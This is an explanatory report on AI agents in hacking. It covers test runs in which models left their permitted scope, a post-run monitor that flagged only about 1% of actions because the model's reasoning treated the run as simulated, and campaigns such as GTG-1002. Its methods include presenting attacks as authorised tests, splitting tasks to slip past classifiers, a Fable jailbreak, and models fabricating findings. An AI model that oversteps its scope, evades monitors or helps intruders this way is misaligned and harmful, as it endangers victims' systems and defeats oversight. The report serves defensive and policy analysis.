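But the model may continue for a reason that persists, and then waiting longer would help much less. Anthropic does not know which explanation is closer to the truth.

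A sealed network would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents, regardless of the models involved. Sealing the network is a less complete solution for OpenAI, whose network was already meant to be sealed except for one narrow function.

### What the incidents say about capability

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence here of hacking skill. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a working company's systems without seeing the source code, and combined them in a long intrusion. Simulated networks could provide only indirect evidence that models were able to do this. The company's security team detected the attack, but only after the agents had gained extensive access.

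In Anthropic's incidents, the models showed more persistence than technical skill. They used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its package, mostly to try to open the accounts it needed. The research model's scan of 9,000 targets led it to one company with an exposed application, so its success is weak evidence of how a typical company would fare.

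All the break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic happened without the safeguards used in public products. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the classifiers in its public products would have blocked the three incidents it had examined in depth. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. We can't infer from these incidents how often public agents overstep their instructions, because nobody has published a comparable count from ordinary use. The incidents also don't show what a determined attacker could get a public model to do.

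### What a sealed test misses

Tighter containment slows research. In July, OpenAI said its first restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold. OpenAI was also investing in automated tests that use its own models to check the new barriers continuously.

Cutting a test off from the internet can also make its results less accurate. The agent cannot download programs or look up recent flaws, so the test may understate what an attacker could do with the same model. Evaluators can install tools and documents beforehand, but they have to guess what an agent will need many hours into an attack. Internet access can also inflate scores, because an agent may find the answers online, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

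Tests of a model's conduct are affected more, because it is hard to simulate the internet convincingly. A model that spots the simulation may cause damage because it considers the damage harmless, or behave well because it knows someone is watching. Evaluators can learn little from either response about how the model would behave on a real network. Anthropic suspects that its training adds to the problem. Many training tasks are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

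A possible compromise is to allow some internet access and stop the run when the agent leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic will consider this for outside evaluators if the monitoring is reliable enough. One of its existing monitors, which reviews records after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour, but the company built them after it knew what to look for.

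## How have attackers used connected models?

Since 2025, spies and criminals have been connecting commercial models to hacking tools to attack strangers, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not want their test agents to do. Many accounts of these attacks come from the companies that sell the models. These companies can read what a customer's agent did but often can't see what happened to the victim. Most other accounts are based on records that somebody found on a machine where an attacker had left them.

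### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed an espionage operation running on Claude Code. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

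Each attack began when a person entered a target. The group had built a harness that split the work into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The harness kept track of the attack, moved it from stage to stage and combined the results, so an operator could pause a campaign and resume it days later.

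Nearly all the hacking programs were ordinary open-source ones, including network scanners, password crackers and tools for attacking databases. Claude used them through MCP servers. One server ran commands on machines set up for penetration testing, another controlled a browser, and others analysed code, tested for vulnerabilities or confirmed that an exploit had worked. The group's own code mostly connected these parts.

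During reconnaissance, Claude used the browser and other tools to catalogue each target's systems, study how its logins worked and look for weaknesses. The case shows that real attackers found browser control worth having, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of this work went through the browser, so it's unclear how much it helped them. In one successful intrusion, Claude also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems without guidance.

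The operators made the main decisions, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to copy out. Anthropic estimates that Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, with 2 to 10 minutes of human work, and 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human work. In these examples, people therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time.

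Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. It based this on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. No one can type instructions that fast, so the operators must have automated much of the work. But pace is weak evidence of who supplied the skill, because a conventional scanner also works faster than anyone can type.

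The estimate also leaves out the work of building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this "the hardest part of this entire system" in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, so some of their approval steps may have been quality control as much as caution.

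The specialised systems that Peng and colleagues tested also tended to report false flags. In an exercise, a false flag only wastes time, but trying an invented password on a real system can also alert its defenders. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It published no error rate, so we can't tell how much the errors contributed to the group's failure at most of its targets. Strong defences or Anthropic's own bans could also explain some of the failures.

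### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers objected almost at once that they could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published none, so a company that suspected it was a victim could not find out from the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners.

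Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI scientist Yann LeCun accuses the company of frightening people so that governments will regulate open models out of existence. A commercial interest is a good reason to want outside confirmation of Anthropic's account, but it isn't evidence that the account is false.

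Others focused on how much the AI contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, or how often people had to step in. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa describes the operation as a hybrid of AI and human direction and doubts the 90% figure. She thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, says the attacks themselves were trivial, but thinks critics who focus on that miss what was new, which is that the AI largely ran the sequence itself.

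The attribution to China also rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic holds. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice, and suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. They may simply have wanted the best model available, since open models were still several months behind.

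MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that many security teams use, now has an entry for the campaign. But *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* draws mainly on Anthropic's report, so it adds no independent confirmation. The 80 to 90% figure is the weakest part of the account because it depends on an undefined unit of work. The description of the tools and approval steps is more convincing, partly because it includes details that make the AI look less impressive.

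### What 832 banned accounts show

One unusual campaign can't tell us how attackers generally use a model. For a broader view, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and matched 13,873 observed actions to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. They also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

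risk score = the actor's threat profile + the model's contribution + the observed or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the score zero. Anthropic adds them instead because it wants to flag cases such as someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. A high score therefore means a case is worrying, not that an attack is likely to succeed.

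Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. With this many accounts, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a change in which accounts Anthropic caught could produce the same result. The unrounded figures are 33.5% and 56.1%, so the ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts went from

0.335 / 0.665 ≈ 0.50 to 0.561 / 0.439 ≈ 1.28

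an increase of about 2.5 times. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to the others, the share would have risen this much even if attackers hadn't changed at all.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they think attackers' behaviour also changed, because more of the activity involved work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. These figures suggest a change in behaviour, though Anthropic may also have become better at recognising work inside networks.

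Over the whole year, most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks:

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it with the common services for controlling other machines remotely. The 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk actor than lateral movement. Part of that relationship may come from the scoring, because they describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. An account that used it would tend to score higher whatever else it did.

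About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but this did not make them more dangerous by Anthropic's measure. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only agentic coding tools, or only the API (which lets other software call the model) had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This seems surprising, given the experiments in which tools greatly changed what a model could do.

The two findings are compatible, because the choice of interface is a poor measure of how someone connected the model to tools. A person can use Claude Code just to write a malicious program, as they might in a chat window, and someone with API access can build a harness as elaborate as GTG-1002's. The sample also contained only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so it left out the many harmless chat users. Among known attackers, the choice of product was a poor indicator of how much harm the model was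 helping them do.

### Does orchestration mark out the most dangerous actors?

Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous actors will increasingly stand out by their orchestration, meaning how they link the stages of an attack so the model can continue from one to the next. Their main example is GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²).

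The low number for lateral movement fits this argument. An attacker can ask for a piece of malware and then use it without the model, but moving through an unfamiliar network requires reading each result before choosing the next step. The few accounts that used the model for lateral movement were probably more likely than others to have let it read the results and choose the next step. A model that both chooses the steps and carries them out can also work on many targets at once, as it did for GTG-1002.

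But the data can't test the claim directly, because MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an AI that links stages by itself, so the classification of 13,873 actions doesn't measure orchestration. The claim rests on one extreme case and a plausible interpretation of it. That case scored highly partly because the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets, and a well-staffed group could have done the same damage with less automation.

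Anthropic's later evidence supports a narrower version of the argument. In its September 2026 report, the company distinguishes autonomy from harm. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Orchestration seems to predict how many targets an attacker can handle better than it predicts the harm to each one.

### What had spread by September 2026

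Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they can show that a kind of attack happened but not how common it was.

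The longest case concerns GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. GTG-20006 went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system from one manufacturer, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

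Attackers usually have to spend time and money replacing malware once a security company learns to recognise it. GTG-20006 gave this work to agents, which checked whether security products detected its programs, then modified and rebuilt any that were caught until the products no longer detected them. The group's members intervened mainly to revise the written instructions, or skills, that guided the agents. Anthropic concludes that such an attacker could, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one worked.

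After breaking in, this group also used automated browsers to link its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, then copied their conversations in bulk. It compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels so that it could redirect guests to malware. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. That report gives some outside support for the account of the attack, but it is not evidence of how much of the work AI did.

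The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, were less selective. They searched the internet for exposed passwords and access keys, then used Claude to work out what each one opened. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The tokens came from a dump of stored sessions, which can yield many at once, so the token count is a poor measure of the effort involved. In another intrusion, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

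This speed matters because the model can figure out an unfamiliar system during the attack. Anthropic found that the operators often did not understand the networks they were in. The operators gave the agent a general goal and let it examine the environment, write programs and try again until it had the data.

Some attackers also no longer have to build their own harness, which Klein had described as the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Publicly available agent frameworks for offensive security provide much of the same structure, and several of the operations used them or versions of them. One of these attackers was GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The extortionist wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

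Another was GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors. The activist also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with older leaks, so that anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

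The attacks in Anthropic's cases were not fully autonomous, because people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Most of the methods were also familiar, relying on stolen passwords, exposed services and machines that nobody had updated. An exception was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One of the group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Models often overstate what they have found, but the group confirmed several flaws in a security product in its own lab.

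### A novice breaks into 14 companies

OALABS, a security research group, gave an independent account of a much less capable attacker. Someone the group knew found the attacker using their server to attack other companies, and copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the attacker's requests, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

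OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes break-ins at at least 14 companies. Claude did most of the work and Codex only a little. The attacker usually gave a vague instruction and left the agent to research the target's services, find a weakness, write the exploit and collect the data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that Claude made up for much of the planning and technical skill the attacker seemed to lack.

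Both models were at least a generation old by then. Across all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex recorded one. When a model objected, the attacker could usually continue by rewording the request as part of an authorised security test.

He also showed his inexperience by asking Claude to help with his CV, which contained his full name, and by later confirming his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. But he was not a complete beginner. His copy of Claude Code had come from a software developer's compromised server, and he had archives of other stolen copies, so he had apparently done this several times.

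The logs also don't confirm that he made money. Claude wrote reports estimating what the stolen data might be worth and, after some objections, suggested ways to profit from it, including extortion. But getting a company to pay takes skills that terminal access doesn't provide. Still, the case is strong evidence for Sperisen and colleagues' prediction that unskilled people would soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, because the logs show who did what.

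### Skill still makes a difference

Amazon investigated an attacker who had more success breaking into networks than moving further inside them. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for devices with login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices themselves. Some victims had several devices, so fewer organisations than devices were affected.

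The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs. In several organisations, the attacker took over the system that manages all user accounts. But most attempts that went beyond the simplest methods failed. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, fix an exploit that failed or find another approach. When a target had good defences, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

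Amazon mostly describes plans and programs that the AI wrote and a person then used. In the OALABS case, the attacker's agent saw the results itself and could change course, which is where the attacker in Amazon's account got stuck. We would expect this difference if a model helps attackers more when it can act on the results it sees. The comparison is loose, because the two attackers had different targets and used AI in different ways, and neither account lists every failed attempt.

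Anthropic concluded from its September cases that intent now separates state groups from criminals more than sophistication does. Cisco Talos researchers came to a different view about skill after collecting AI logs that hackers had left on various machines. They conclude in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Novices produced malware that technically worked but was limited and hard to improve. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems, or found several previously unknown flaws to disclose or sell.

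One operator in the Cisco logs knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming. He relied on AI to build and run a system that checked which of millions of addresses were still active, often telling it only what result he wanted. The system worked badly. A basic method for proving that the messages were genuine stayed broken throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting the mail. He noticed that some of the statistics made no sense, and much of the AI's later work was fixing problems it had caused.

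Another attacker, who harvested passwords and source code from vulnerable web servers, gave an AI standing instructions to run several research agents in parallel before writing code for any new service. The resulting tools collected thousands of files, but they mislabelled vulnerabilities and had features that didn't work as advertised. An attacker who lacks the subject knowledge to catch such errors may never realise that the agent has missed something, as with the false findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

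The disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because agents have enabled both people with little skill and experts to do more. The OALABS case shows this for people with little skill. A lone activist can now run an operation that once needed a team, but a state intelligence service is still more capable because it has the same agents and more experience using them.

Google's analysts, who draw on Gemini data and investigations of break-ins, also describe growing use. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers became more productive in reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing the use of AI on an industrial scale. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by one of the team, adds that Google had found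 its first case of a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

Google also examined Xanthorox, a service that connected commercial models, with their safeguards bypassed, to open-source MCP servers. Its sellers, however, advertise it to criminals as an independent AI model. Criminals who couldn't connect a model to tools themselves could therefore pay someone else to do it.

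### Whom do the reports leave out?

A model provider can observe attackers only when they use its models, so Anthropic's reports can't show how many attackers use a competitor's model or run an open one on their own machines. Attackers who choose an open model to avoid monitoring may well be more careful than those in the reports, so the reports could be biased as well as incomplete.

Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker believed to be in Zhuhai, China, tried Claude Code and Codex but gave them only minor jobs. For the main work, he connected DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to an open-source agent framework. Anthropic and OpenAI would have seen only the minor jobs and might have classified him as someone who occasionally asked for help.

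Stolen accounts also hide attackers. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI access for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activity at first looks to the provider like the legitimate customer's. The provider may eventually connect it to the attacker, as Anthropic did in these cases, but we can't know how many other cases Anthropic missed.

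Recovered logs don't rely on a provider's description of an attack, but they over-represent careless attackers. The attacker in Amazon's case left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. The man in the OALABS case ran his agents on a machine whose owner could copy everything, and the attacker in Unit 42's case accidentally shared his home folder with the internet. A competent spy would be less likely to make such mistakes. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in Cisco's collection mostly used closed models, but the logs came from machines running products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so they are a poor guide to how many attackers use open models.

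Provider records and recovered logs both show agents doing reconnaissance, writing exploits and collecting data in real intrusions, with people giving fairly general instructions. Both also show models making things up or building things that don't work. This agreement is more valuable because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Neither is enough to calculate the share of all attackers who use agents or the share of agent attacks that succeed. For example, calculating a success rate from a list of 14 breached companies would also require the number of companies that the attacker tried and failed to enter.

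### The same attackers without AI

Anthropic uses the word uplift for the extra harm that an attacker can do with AI:

uplift = harm with AI − harm without AI

The published cases provide some evidence about the first quantity and almost none about the second. Klein's figure of ten people for GTG-1002 is an informed guess, and so is Amazon's judgement that the attacker it described would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. Neither company could watch the same people attempt the same attack without a model.

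Connected models may have made only a modest difference to some of these attacks. Criminals were trying common passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed, and a conventional program can do it across thousands of machines. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The search used an existing scanner. AI probably made it quicker to build the system around the scanner, but a competent programmer could have built it without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, so the size of its recent ones isn't a measure of how much Claude helped.

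The uplift was probably greatest for the man in the OALABS logs. Someone who doesn't know how to break into a system has to learn, hire someone, buy a ready-made tool or give up, but he had an agent that worked it out for him. The logs don't show which of those he would have done without the agent, or how many of the 14 companies were vulnerable to a simple automated attack.

The RAND study doesn't fill the gap either, because its participants had only chatbots, and the later test gave the same challenges to agents working almost alone. Neither tested the arrangement used by most of the attackers described here, in which a person chooses targets and checks results while an agent does the work.

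## What can model providers do to prevent misuse?

Most of the attackers described above ran their own harness but used a model on someone else's servers, so every request passed through the model's provider. The provider can decide who gets an account, train the model to refuse, block a request as it arrives, look for patterns in requests over days or weeks, and ban the customer. These measures use different information, so an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. An attacker who has downloaded the model avoids all of them except the trained refusals.

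### Deciding who gets the model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, as part of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

The head start was fairly short. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* reports Anthropic's estimate that similar systems could be widely available within six to 12 months. AISI found in December that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so the low end of the estimate was about right. Six months helps an organisation that can find a flaw, fix it and install the update in that time, but it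 doesn't help protect machines that nobody updates.

Since June, Anthropic has offered the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone but blocks much security work, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic gives some customers Mythos's results without letting them prompt the model. Claude Security, a product for companies, runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a user can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a list of flaws can't ask for an exploit. The list would still help an intruder who had stolen the code, since a vulnerability report can be a starting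 point for writing an exploit.

### Verifying security professionals

Penetration testers need a model that will attack things. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the safeguards for them in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
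| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

An individual applicant must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

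These checks establish who someone is and what they do for a living, but not whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. The same person can also do both legitimate and criminal hacking. Defense Access is meant partly for bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws. In Anthropic's September report, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted.

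Attackers can also gain a verified customer's permissions by stealing that customer's access key. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Defense Access currently requires customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have ended the affiliates' access within a week, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

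OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team.

### What the model refuses by itself

Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds less computation than any other safeguard, because the model already reads the conversation. The model can also explain why it refused and offer a safer alternative. In its September tests, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% with no system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product.

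An attacker who builds a harness writes the system prompt, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even that figure may be optimistic for an agent, because models sometimes make tool calls for requests they would refuse in chat. The test also covers subjects such as drugs and violence, so it doesn't specifically measure how often the model refuses to hack.

Reviewers at Anthropic found that in long conversations Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not check. This is a serious weakness, because GTG-1002 and the man in the OALABS logs both described their attacks as authorised tests. Better training could make the model less likely to accept such claims, but it might then refuse honest penetration testers, who describe their work in the same words.

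### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is separate from the model, so an attacker who gets the model to comply must still get past the classifier. Anthropic runs its cyber classifiers in two stages. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything related to hacking. A second language model then reviews the flagged conversations, along with the probe's output, and decides whether to block them. The first stage has to use little compute because it screens all traffic, while the second can be slower and more thorough.

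When a model has connectors, classifiers that read only the user's messages can miss misuse. A user's instruction may be only a few vague words, as it often was in the OALABS logs, while the tool results show someone's password database. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says its classifiers also check files, search results and content from connectors.

When a security request to Fable is blocked, most of Anthropic's products pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. The classifiers were triggered so consistently during Anthropic's hacking tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. For software that calls the model through the API, blocked requests go to another model only if the customer sets this up. OpenAI introduced similar rerouting with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

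Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, and described how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each one:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, exploit development, lateral movement | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
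| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Much of reconnaissance falls into the low-risk category, so an attacker can expect more help with finding a target than with breaking into it. An attacker might well want a browser agent to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), scrape pages and evade bot detection. These classifiers don't cover those tasks, though other classifiers cover some of them.

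The restrictions have changed since July. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code, which attackers often lack.

### Limits on browser agents

Browser products add their own restrictions. When Anthropic released a version of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, users granted access site by site, and the agent asked before making a purchase, publishing anything or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site completely, including financial services. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, released that October, could not download files or install extensions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as banks so the user could watch. In December 2025 Google described similar confirmations for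 Chrome's agent and a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal.

Most of these measures protect the user from a hijacked or mistaken agent. They do much less when the user is the attacker, because he will approve each action and the second model would detect no mismatch between the agent's actions and his goal. Blocked sites and missing functions do constrain a malicious user, but he can avoid the product by connecting a model to an ordinary browser-automation library through the API, much as GTG-1002 used an MCP server to control its browser. The remaining defenses are then the model's refusals, the classifiers and the provider's account monitoring.

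### When every step looks legitimate

An intruder and a penetration tester may scan the same network, try the same weakness and look for the same passwords. Only the tester has permission, and it is usually in a contract that the model isn't shown. Anthropic makes the same point about its high-risk category, where the judgement depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. An attacker can also split a job into tasks that each have an innocent explanation, as GTG-1002 did.

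Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the company's testers sent more than 6,500 requests, working on tasks that required an exploit for a publicly known flaw. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they made some progress by splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that the rules allowed, and by not telling the model the target or the overall objective. When they stated the objective, the classifiers blocked the request.

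Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, which would mean the testers gained little from Fable. Giving the weaker model the same tasks by itself would test this, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

Splitting a task also has drawbacks for the attacker. The testers had to do a lot of work by hand, and they gave up the feedback loop that makes a connected model so useful. A harness can automate some of the manual work, as GTG-1002's did.

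Two other groups had less success against Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan asked for 100 pieces of harmful information and 100 that were dual-use, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions. It also got the model to identify known flaws, which the rules permit, but got no working exploits. These results are good evidence that getting harmful help from Fable takes real effort, but weaker evidence about what an attacker with months to spend could get.

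### How bad is a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. One led to the suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

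During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The jailbreak was real, but an attacker could have gotten the same help from other models.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale based on this idea. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the other scores don't count. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before the flaw was public, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft scale is sensible,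 but it depends on knowing what other models can do, which changes every few months.

### Looking at whole sessions and accounts

A provider can also keep records and judge a customer's behaviour as a whole. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other customers do. If each request adds independent evidence, then after n of them

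odds that the customer is an attacker = (1/999) × 2ⁿ

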